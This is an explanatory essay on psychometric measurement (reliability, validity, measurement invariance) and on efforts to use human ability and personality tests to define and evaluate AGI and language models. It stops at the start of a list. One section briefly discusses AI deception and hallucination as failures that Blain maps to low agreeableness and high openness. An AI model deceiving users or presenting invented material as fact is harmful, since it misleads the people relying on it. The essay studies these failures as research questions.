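# Using psychology's measures of ability, personality, values and emotion to design and evaluate artificial general intelligence

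## What is a psychological trait, and how is one measured?

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures properties of people that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, personality, values and emotional skill. Its first instruments, developed more than a century ago, were intelligence tests. Questionnaires about personality and attitudes came later. In recent years, researchers have applied these instruments to artificial intelligence. Some use a theory of human ability to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Others give personality and values questionnaires to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, or try to train chosen traits into them. All of these projects rely on the reasoning behind the original tests, some of which only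 makes sense when the test-taker is one person among many.

### From answers to a score

Psychologists use the term "construct" for a property that they infer from answers or behaviour. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, give anxiety and self-esteem as examples, and note that physics also has constructs, such as energy. A trait is a construct that describes a lasting difference between people in how they tend to think, feel or act. For example, people who chat to strangers at parties also tend to speak up in other company, and "extraversion" is the name for whatever unobserved property ties such behaviours together.

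The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, a public library of questionnaire statements, includes an extraversion scale with only four items. A respondent rates how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Two of the items are forward-keyed, which means that agreement points to more extraversion. The other two are reverse-keyed, so agreement points to less. Under the IPIP scoring rules the scorer keeps the number for a forward-keyed answer, flips it for a reverse-keyed one (5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and so on) and adds everything up. Here is one imaginary respondent:

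| Item | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 1 | 5 |

The total is 18, on a scale that runs from 4 to 20. The reverse-keyed items are there to catch response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the statement. Someone who ticks 5 all the way down gets 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, the exact midpoint. Had all four items been forward-keyed, the same careless respondent would have come out as a maximal extravert. (Response bias turns out to be a serious nuisance with language models.)

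Asking four questions is better than asking one because any single answer also depends on things other than the trait. For example, a sociable person with poor hearing may avoid parties because of the noise. Over several items, such influences partly cancel out, leaving what the items have in common.

A score of 18 means little until somebody compares it with other people's scores. The instructions for a longer IPIP questionnaire also tell respondents to make a comparison as they answer, by describing themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age.

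### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across items, occasions or raters. Its standard definition comes from classical test theory, which Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, of a discussion of the subject, set out in a few lines. A person's observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

The true score has nothing mystical about it. It is the average that the person would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores, across a group of people, that comes from variance in their true scores:

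reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Researchers can't repeat a test endlessly on people who remember the questions, so they estimate reliability indirectly. One way is to test the same people again much later. According to the IPIP, scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.75 for the short extraversion scale and 0.62 for the matching agreeableness scale.

The other common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, needs only one sitting. It captures how far the items rise and fall together. For k items,

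α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so their ratio is 1 and alpha is 0. If the items are positively correlated, people who score high on one tend to score high on the others, so the totals spread out further and alpha rises towards 1. Bland and Altman (1997), in *Statistics notes*, calculate alpha for a ten-item questionnaire about daily activities for patients with a disorder of the spinal cord in the neck. The item variances add up to 11.16 and the variance of the totals is 77.44, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 11.16/77.44), or 0.95. They regard 0.7 to 0.8 as satisfactory for comparing groups, but want at least 0.90 when a clinician will act on one patient's score.

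A longer questionnaire can have a much higher alpha even if its items are no better. In *Temperament and personality*, a study of stress reactions in healthy adolescents, two extraversion items from a very brief questionnaire correlated at 0.40 and had an alpha of 0.57. Four items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.73.

It is also easy to read too much into alpha. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items about sociability and ten about tidiness. If the items within each set correlate at 0.5 and the two sets are unrelated, alpha for the whole questionnaire is 0.86, which looks excellent even though the test mixes two separate traits. Sijtsma and Pfadt insist that alpha does not show whether items measure one trait, because it depends on the average covariance between items and ignores how the covariances are distributed. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense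 of Cronbach's alpha*, add that alpha belongs to the scores of a particular sample, so investigators should compute it each time instead of relying on a published figure. This clearly applies to anyone who gives a human questionnaire to a machine.

### Validity

A test can be reliable and still measure nothing. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the example of adding together a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The sum is meaningless, but its reliability is high because it should come out nearly the same when the same adults are measured again.

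Gignac and Szodorai describe a more lifelike case, in which two college students practised remembering strings of digits. A typical adult can hold about seven. After some 250 hours of practice, one student reached 68 and the other 82. Both would presumably have scored about as well a week later. But the 82 was not a sign of a hugely superior memory, because this kind of training hardly transfers. In later research, practice with digits failed to improve people's span for letters. The digit-span test, which for most people indicates something about memory in general, had come to measure these two students' practice with digits.

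Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment. The simplest kind of evidence is criterion validity. In the procedure Cronbach and Meehl describe, the investigator gives people the test, independently measures the outcome of interest for the same people, and computes the correlation. For the extraversion scale, the outcome could be the number of people each respondent talks to in a month.

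Construct validity requires more evidence, because for most traits no single outcome can show that a test measures the trait. Researchers instead check the pattern of relations that the theory of the trait predicts. Extraversion scores, for example, should agree with other extraversion measures (convergent validity), should not merely duplicate a measure of tidiness (discriminant validity), and should correlate with the behaviour that the theory predicts. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) reports five studies in which the short scale showed a pattern of convergent, discriminant and criterion validity comparable to that of other Big Five questionnaires.

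Not every psychological test has been well validated in humans. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. When a test fails to find a trait in a machine, the reason may sometimes be that the test is weak. Even a test that is well validated in humans isn't automatically valid for machines, because the validation studies examine what the answers mean when humans give them.

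### Comparing two groups

Comparing a trait across two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both groups. Suppose researchers want to know whether students are more extraverted than retired farmers. A student and a farmer may be equally outgoing, but the farmer gives a low rating to the item about talking to people at parties because he seldom goes to them. The difference in their scores then comes from the item rather than from their extraversion.

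Psychometricians make this precise by treating the expected answer to an item as a straight-line function of the trait:

expected answer = intercept + loading × trait level

The loading is how strongly the answer varies with the trait. The intercept is the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which examines a depression questionnaire, describes three increasingly strict levels of measurement invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups; without it, researchers cannot compare scale scores at all. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, the requirement that fails in the farmer's case, and is necessary for comparing group averages.

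Even among humans, tests quite often fail to give comparable scores across groups. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples and found that the scales reached metric invariance but not scalar invariance. Correlations within the two samples could therefore be compared, but differences between their averages called for caution. Saying that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person also assumes scalar invariance, and chatbots differ from people far more than Turkish speakers differ from English speakers.

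### Four families of constructs

Psychologists measured cognitive abilities first, and the method they used, factor analysis, shaped the whole field. It explains the correlations among many test scores by a few underlying variables, called factors. Suppose a single factor explains the correlations among three tests, with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for visual puzzles and 0.6 for memory span. The correlation between each pair of tests should then be the product of their loadings, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. In practice, the analyst starts with the observed correlations, finds loadings that would reproduce them, and adds more factors if one leaves too much unexplained. Gignac and Szodorai report that practically all tests of human ability correlate positively, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that a single general factor, known as g, typically accounts for 35 to 50 per cent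 of the variance in a test battery. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, perhaps the best-known account of these abilities, arranges them in three layers. The bottom layer consists of narrow abilities such as reading comprehension and spatial relations. These are grouped into 17 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. The top layer is g, though some CHC theorists are lukewarm about it and let users of the theory leave it out.

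Ability tests measure a person's best performance on questions with correct answers, whereas personality questionnaires measure what a person is usually like, mostly through self-report. The dominant model of personality, the Big Five, grew out of factor analyses of how people describe themselves and one another. Its traits are openness (a typical IPIP item is "Have a vivid imagination"), conscientiousness ("Get chores done right away"), extraversion, agreeableness ("Sympathize with others' feelings") and neuroticism ("Have frequent mood swings"). The number five is based on which descriptions tend to go together, and some competing models have a different number of traits. The version of the short questionnaire with these items adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which it measures entirely with reverse-keyed items about entitlement and a taste for luxury.

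Values concern what people think worth pursuing, which can differ from how they behave. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A later refinement splits them into nineteen. His theory is distinctive in arranging the values in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Since some respondents rate everything as important, researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating, so that a score measures a value's importance relative to the others.

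The term "emotional intelligence" covers two different constructs. In ability tests, respondents solve problems, such as identifying the emotion a face expresses, judging how a feeling is likely to change, or choosing what would calm an angry colleague. It is hard to decide which answers are right, so test-makers have relied on the judgement of experts or of the majority. In trait tests, respondents rate their own emotional skill and habits, as on a personality questionnaire. The two kinds of score correlate only weakly in humans. A claim that an AI system "has high emotional intelligence" therefore means very little unless we know which kind of test the system took.

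### Shared faculties and individual differences

Psychologists use the word "intelligence" in two senses that outsiders often confuse. It can mean the faculties that nearly all humans share, such as learning, remembering, reasoning and using language, or it can mean the differences between people in how well they do these things. IQ scores and g concern these differences. If everyone had exactly the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to the correlations between tests, so factor analysis could not find it, even though everyone could still remember things.

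The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the foremost defenders of g, made the same distinction. According to Gignac and Szodorai, he held that regarding g as a psychological process is a misunderstanding. Because g exists only as a pattern in the differences between people, nobody could discover it by experimenting on himself alone, the way Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory.

There is some evidence for a similar pattern within individual people. Gignac and Szodorai cite an experiment by Schmiedek and colleagues, in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. To some extent, a person's good days on one test were also good days on the others, especially for working memory and memory for events, although the link was weaker than the one between people. Gignac and Szodorai take this as support for a common cognitive foundation, but grant that the sample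 was small and the tests too narrow to measure g well. The result also seems to fit more modest explanations, such as a bad night's sleep lowering several scores at once.

In rival accounts called network models, narrow abilities strengthen one another, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading enlarges the vocabulary. This mutual support can produce positive correlations among all the abilities without a general ability as their common cause. A factor, whether general ability or extraversion, is therefore a summary of how scores vary in a population, and it may or may not correspond to a part of anyone's mind.

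People who talk about AGI usually use "general" in the first sense, to mean that a system can do many different things. Gignac and Szodorai instead define AGI in the second sense, as shared variance in performance across AI systems. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual-cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. To make both measurable, they replace the novel goal with a novel standardized task that has verifiably correct answers.

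The word "maximal" in these definitions distinguishes capacity from habit, since people's measured intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. The word "novel" excludes the students with their digits and anyone else who has rehearsed the test. An examiner can usually find out whether the puzzles are new to a person, but this is much harder to establish for a system whose training text includes a large part of the public internet.

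### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

The first stage of an LLM's training adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as a shy teenager's or a salesman's. Developers then narrow this range through post-training, in which they train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output until it reliably behaves as an assistant with a recognisable manner. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, also shapes its behaviour. A line such as "You are a reserved librarian" is enough to change the model's persona, the character it presents.

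To administer the extraversion scale, a researcher puts the instructions, a statement and the five options into a prompt and records the number the model returns. This requires choices that hardly arise with humans. The instruction to compare oneself with people of the same sex and age has no clear meaning for a model, so the researcher must either rewrite it or accept that the model will answer as some assumed character. The researcher must also decide whether to present all the items in one conversation or start a new one for each. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues from, so they can influence its later ones. Separate conversations remove that influence, but then no conversation contains the whole questionnaire.

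The model's answer also involves chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, the probabilities at temperature 0.5 are about 0.69 and 0.31, and close to zero the answer is "4" almost every time. Ten identical answers at temperature zero are therefore not evidence that a trait is stable. To measure the spread, researchers ask the same question in many fresh conversations, and some also vary the wording or the order of the options.

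Repeated sampling from a model comes close to the endless repetitions of classical test theory, since a fresh conversation retains nothing from earlier ones. But a hundred runs of one model with one prompt are a hundred measurements of a single respondent, all with the same true score, T. The variance of T is therefore zero, and so is reliability as the theory defines it, however consistent the answers are. To estimate reliability, the researcher has to choose a population whose members differ in the trait, such as many different models or one model under many personas. High reliability means that the scale can distinguish between models in the first case, and between the characters that one model plays in the second.

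## Why use human psychological traits to design an AI?

Researchers use human traits for three purposes. Some define success by a trait, so that building an intelligent machine means building one that does well on intelligence tests. Others use the tests only to evaluate existing systems. Still others want to train a system to have a trait, for example by making a chatbot more agreeable. One project can combine these purposes, but each needs different evidence. If high scores define success, the tests have to cover all of intelligence. A test used for evaluation only has to be valid for the machines that take it. Training a system to have a trait is worthwhile only if the trait affects what the system does outside of tests.

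### Psychometric AI

The idea of a machine that takes intelligence tests is almost as old as AI. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained that psychologists studied small pieces of cognition and never put them together. One remedy he proposed was to build a single program that would take a standard intelligence test (Bringsjord, 2011, *Psychometric artificial intelligence*), but hardly anyone tried it.

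In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) made doing well on psychological tests the goal of the whole field of AI. They defined "psychometric AI" as the field that builds systems able to do at least reasonably well on every mental test that psychologists have validated, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. One of their example tests asks people to list unusual uses for tin cans. They had first called an agent intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence, but they found this too narrow.

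Bringsjord and Schimanski preferred mental tests to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In 2003, passing the Turing test was so remote a goal that engineers could not tell whether they were getting closer. Mental tests break the problem into smaller pieces, and psychologists have already validated them on people. They expected that an agent able to pass these tests would, as a side effect, be capable of many other high-level feats.

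Their own test-taker was PERI, a robot with a camera, an arm and a two-fingered gripper. They wanted it to get through the WAIS, a widely used intelligence test for adults. One part it mastered was Block Design, which involves arranging coloured blocks to match a picture. PERI first recorded every side of every block. Its program then treated the target picture as one piece and looked for a block that matched. If none did, it divided the picture into two pieces, then three, and so on until every piece had a matching block. This took less than a second of processor time, and the same method would work on any similar puzzle with pieces the gripper could hold.

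PERI is neatly engineered, but it isn't clear what its score measures. Block Design is informative about people because those who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests. PERI's method would not help it explain why car tyres are made of rubber, the sort of question found in another part of the WAIS. Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues in *AI Evaluation* that designers build so much knowledge of the task into a specialised system that we end up evaluating the designers. In his view, the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

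### Could narrow skills pass every test?

*A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI* (Besold, 2014) points out that there are only finitely many accepted intelligence tests at any given time, so an engineer could write a separate module for each, plus a program that recognises the test and runs the right module. The resulting system would pass every test, but hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. Adding tests of creativity and mechanical ability would mean writing more modules, but it wouldn't obviously rule out this approach.

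Bringsjord and Schimanski reply that the class of tests is open-ended. They accept the challenge of building a PERI that can pass tests it has never seen, on the sole condition that each test has had the usual statistical validation. Since new tests can always appear, no stock of ready-made modules would be enough.

The reply rules out the modules, but nobody can administer every test that psychologists might one day validate. For this reason Besold rejects the open-ended reading as a standard of evaluation and assumes that the definition must refer to the tests available at a given time. A compromise would be to keep some tests secret until the system is finished, and treat its scores on them as an estimate of how it would do on others. Exams for humans work roughly this way. But passing tests would then no longer be the definition of intelligence, only evidence of it that can be misleading.

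Besold also doubts that the tests measure intelligence directly even in people. The tests measure performance that correlates with what we call intelligence, and psychologists justify some of those correlations by little more than plausibility and general agreement. A machine could therefore beat humans on every existing test and still lack something that nobody had thought to test. He still values the tests because they make progress measurable, and he expects any human-level system to do well on them eventually.

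Language models have changed the practical side of this dispute. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, regard them as the first systems to begin to show the versatility that psychometric AI called for. One model can attempt almost any written test by reading its instructions, so nobody has to write a separate module for each test. A newer difficulty is data contamination, which means that the test questions may have been in the model's training data.

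### McPherson's case for psychometric AGI

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, applies the approach to AGI, which he defines as an AI that can perform tasks across a huge number of domains, including some that were unknown when it was built. He uses twelve criteria from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter to compare two ways of detecting AGI. The first is a single task that a system passes or fails, such as making coffee, founding a successful company or creating something its designers cannot explain. The second is a psychometric benchmark, which scores a system on a battery of tasks. His examples of benchmarks are a set of maths olympiad problems for primary schools and ARC, François Chollet's collection of abstract puzzles.

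| Criterion | Single tests, according to McPherson | Psychometric benchmarks, according to McPherson |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | One task can't show adaptation to new ones | Scores can predict later performance; tasks can be new to the system |
| Informativeness | Pass or fail | A number that reveals small gains |
| Range | No quantitative scale | From one task solved to all of them |
| Generality | Uninformative about animals and simpler systems | Suits any agent, given appropriate tasks |
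| Dynamism | "Failed" is a poor signal to learn from | Unknown tasks can test learning |
| Bias | Favours human-like intelligence | Can avoid or state assumed knowledge |
| Fundamentalism | A task may later turn out not to need general intelligence | Can evolve as understanding improves |
| Formality | Open to interpretation | Mathematical tasks and scoring |
| Objectiveness | Human judges decide | A formal rule decides |
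| Completeness of definition | Setting and rules partly unspecified | Full specification possible |
| Universality | Tasks that interest humans | Any tasks |
| Practicality | Slow and costly | Automatic |

McPherson concludes that the psychometric approach is better on every criterion, but the comparison may be unfair. Much of the right-hand column describes what a well-designed benchmark could do, whereas the middle column describes the faults of existing tests. Some of those tests also fit the middle column badly. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test is not really pass or fail, because it reports the percentage of human jobs that a machine can perform. The Piaget-MacGyver Room requires an agent to pass any test that someone can construct from a fixed set of ingredients, and Bringsjord, who devised it with a colleague, presented it as psychometric AGI.

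The bigger gap in McPherson's argument is evidence of validity. He states that benchmark scores can be shown to correlate with performance in future tests, but he gives no data for AI systems, and validating tests in people doesn't show that they are valid for AI. His point about unseen tasks is stronger because it directly addresses the objection about narrow skills. He doesn't specify which abilities the battery should cover; later proposals use the list in CHC theory.

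### Machine psychology

A benchmark can reveal that a system adapts to new tasks without giving engineers any idea of how to build one that does. Robert Johansson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, borrows a part of psychology that might help with this, the study of learning. (In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Thilo Hagendorff uses the same name for something else, treating language models as participants in psychological experiments.)

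In *Machine Psychology*, Johansson (2024) assumes that adaptation is central to general intelligence. Following the behaviourist tradition, he defines learning as a change in behaviour due to regularities in the environment. In operant conditioning, the regularity is between an action and what follows it. For example, a thirsty rat learns to press a lever when it hears classical music, because doing so brings water.

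Johansson's learner is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, which the AI researcher Pei Wang designed to reason with too little knowledge and limited computing resources. NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. If the belief held in w⁺ out of w relevant observations, then

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

Suppose pressing the lever during classical music brought water 3 times out of 4. The frequency is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.8. After 30 successes out of 40, the frequency is still 0.75, but the confidence rises to about 0.98. The system tries actions at random, forms beliefs about which ones lead to its goal, and uses those beliefs to choose what to do next.

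Johansson gave the system three tasks. In the simplest, it had to learn which of two stimuli to choose, and it reached 100 per cent correct responses. In another, he reversed the rule midway, and the system adjusted. In the last, the right choice depended on an additional cue, and the system achieved high accuracy.

Animals can learn such things too, so to get to human intelligence Johansson turns to relational frame theory, the theory that language and reasoning grow out of a learned ability to relate things in ways that their physical properties don't dictate. A child learns that a small coin can be worth more than a large one. From such relations, the learner can derive others that nobody taught. If A is the opposite of B, then B is the opposite of A. If B is also the opposite of C, then A and C are the same. And if C turns out to be dangerous, the learner will avoid A as well. According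 to his Stockholm University profile, Johansson's research starts from the premise that general-purpose intelligence can be seen as an instance of this kind of responding, which is a large claim.

In *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, Johansson and Hammer (2026) review the programme's progress. After the conditioning tasks, NARS learned to match identical items and applied the rule to new ones. It then learned to treat two stimuli as interchangeable because the same action led to the goal when either was present, and it applied what it later learned about one to the other. Most recently, it derived relations of sameness and opposition that it had not been taught.

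These results come from developers testing their own system, which they extended as the tasks became harder. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* mentions additional inference mechanisms for the study of interchangeable stimuli. The experiments show that a machine can do these things when someone builds in suitable mechanisms, but they don't show that the sequence leads to general intelligence. Researchers can use the experiments without accepting the whole theory. For example, *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper on a quite different kind of system, recommends relational frame theory as a source of experimental designs for testing relational reasoning.

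A theory of learning is a different kind of design target from a trait. A trait summarises differences within a population, so designing for one specifies a result (a high score) but not how to reach it. A theory of learning describes how one learner changes with experience. Researchers can test it on a single machine, and it suggests working on conditioning before abstract relations, but it doesn't specify the mechanism to build. Johansson separates the experimenter's procedure, its effect on behaviour and the mechanism that produces the effect, and he defines learning by the effect. A rat, NARS and a neural network could therefore all show operant conditioning through different mechanisms. In his project, the mechanism comes from Wang's logic.

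Johansson argues for a new approach partly because of the limits of existing models. In an interview with the telecoms company Orange, he said that they could not generalise knowledge or adapt to unfamiliar environments. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise cites the persistent difficulty of ARC for large neural networks. That evidence is now out of date. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reported that this language model scored 97.5 per cent on the original version of ARC. The score doesn't show whether such models can keep learning from the consequences of their actions, as Johansson wants.

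### Extreme traits as warnings

The personality psychologist Scott Blain is interested in traits because extreme levels of them are linked to problems in people. On his web page *Personality Meets AI*, he links very high openness to apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns where there are none, and to a risk of psychosis. He suggests that the corresponding AI failure is hallucination, in which a model presents invented material as fact. He pairs low agreeableness with social manipulation in people and deception in AI, and high neuroticism with depression and anxiety in people and pessimistic outputs in AI.

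Blain argues that the parallel should hold because personality traits reflect variation in basic mechanisms, such as pattern detection and sensitivity to reward and punishment, that have counterparts in AI. His research on people involved more than 20,000 participants, but the page reports no results for AI. It describes work in development, including add-on modules that would give a language model a chosen trait profile, and "model organisms", which are systems with calibrated traits that researchers could study under stress.

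So far, only an analogy supports the mapping in machines, and the pairing of openness with hallucination looks weak. A person with apophenia sees patterns in noise, but a language model that invents a court case may just be producing a plausible continuation when it lacks the facts, without having detected any false pattern.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could train several versions of one model to different levels of openness, show them random sequences and count how often each version reports a pattern. They could also count invented facts in answers to obscure questions. Blain's idea would gain support if both kinds of error rose with openness but did not rise as much with another trait, such as extraversion. It would gain more if a model's trait scores predicted its failures better than direct tests for those failures did. If they didn't, a developer worried about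 deception could test for it directly and would not need to measure agreeableness.

### What researchers have studied so far

The review by Ye and colleagues shows how far AI researchers now borrow from psychology beyond measures of intelligence. It covers studies that apply psychological measurement to language models and excludes those that use models to assess people. It also excludes ordinary benchmarking, which ranks models by their performance on particular tasks, usually without carefully defining the ability behind that performance.

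The review's personality category includes traits, values, morality, and attitudes and opinions. Its cognition category includes heuristics and biases, social interaction (with emotional understanding), the psychology of language, and learning and cognitive capabilities. Ye and colleagues also sort the work by purpose into evaluation, validation (checks of reliability and validity), and enhancement, which includes changing a model's traits, making it safer, and improving its reasoning. Psychometric AI, which defines success by test scores, appears mainly in their account of the period before language models.

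The quality of this literature is uneven. Ye and colleagues include studies that only give a model a questionnaire and report its score, but they consider these studies of limited scientific value. Many of the models in their summary of findings belong to the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, so particular scores may be poor evidence about current systems. They report that more advanced models usually scored high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but that the same model could display different traits when the topic or the instructions changed. This is a problem for Blain, because a trait that shifts between conversations is a poor basis for predicting failures.

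Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. This definition is enough for describing or adjusting a chatbot's manner. But we can't use it to explain a model's deception by its low agreeableness, because the deception may just be part of the pattern that "low agreeableness" describes.

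## Can a theory of human intelligence define AGI?

CHC theory provides the list of abilities that McPherson's proposed battery lacked. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns that list into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a broader list and a more careful comparison with people. Psychology supplies the abilities in both cases, but the researchers still have to decide how to test a machine for them and how much of each is enough.

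### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least the same level of skill in them. Kevin McGrew, one of the developers of CHC theory, is a co-author. The definition has ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and each domain splits its points among narrower abilities. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

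| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
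| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The rules for earning points vary. Induction is worth four of the ten points for reasoning, and the examiner tests it with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a 3 × 3 grid of patterns has one cell missing. The AI takes them once in pictures and once in words, each time earning one point if it reaches the human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. For long-term storage, the examiner might tell the AI a story, give it another 48 hours' worth of experience, and then ask about the story in a new session with external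 tools switched off. Avoiding hallucination is worth four points, which a model can earn only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that cut its rate from 40 to 6 per cent would still earn none of them, so its total would not reflect the improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a new model and publish an estimate. But in August 2026, their website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. These scores are too old to be a good guide to today's systems.

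### How the weights change the verdict

The published total is a plain sum. For GPT-5, 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Here is what happens to the same ten scores under other rules:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27% | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, literacy and mathematics; the other seven share 40% | 41% | 74% |
| 20% each for the three memory domains; the other seven share 40% | 24% | 44% |
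| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores, take the tenth root) | 0% | 0% |
| Domains with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 under any weighting, because it did at least as well in every domain. The weights also don't affect what counts as AGI under the official definition, since a total of 100 per cent requires full marks in every domain. But they greatly affect estimates of how far a model is from AGI. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent could have been 44 or 74 per cent with different weights.

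Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of sixteen CHC broad abilities, and counts six physical or sensory ones that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. On that list, long-term storage and retrieval form a single ability. If we merge those two domains, leaving nine with equal weights, GPT-5's score rises to 61 per cent.

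Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to stay agnostic about which abilities matter most. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving it extra weight, but the same correlation may not hold in AI systems. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia. A government rule that applied to any AI scoring above 85 per cent would cover such a system, unless the rule also required at least half marks in every domain. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

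*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises uneven ability. The score combines a range of averages, from ones in which a strong domain can make up for a weak one to ones in which it can't. GPT-5 scores about 24 per cent, compared with a plain average that the paper gives as 58 per cent. CHC theory doesn't specify how large the penalty for a weak domain should be, so researchers again have to choose.

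*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory that they can't revise to suit a verdict. It objects that they still choose the weights, the memory conditions, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt the tests. The objection seems to me only partly right about the weights, which don't affect a score of 100 per cent, but the adaptation of the tests matters at every level of the scale.

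### Abilities that everyone has

Because CHC theory grew out of factor analysis, it can overlook abilities that nearly all adults share to the same degree. A machine might lack such an ability, and a test battery that strictly followed the theory would not test for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet this objection by including many tasks that people find trivial, such as predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Their appendix links many of the tests to a specific CHC ability, but not those for planning, working out what others believe or avoiding hallucination. All three are sensible things to test in a language model, but the researchers included them because they judged them important, so the theory alone did not produce the list.

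The battery is also harder than its definition suggests. Full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariate calculus and a place in the top tenth of people on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered all the tested dimensions, and that a college degree isn't enough to reach it. A system could therefore match most well-educated adults and still fall well short of AGI.

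### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), criticises earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Its own list of abilities draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. These methods can reveal abilities that everyone shares. For example, studying a patient who can no longer form new memories shows what memory contributes, even if healthy people barely differ in it.

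Eight of the faculties are basic:

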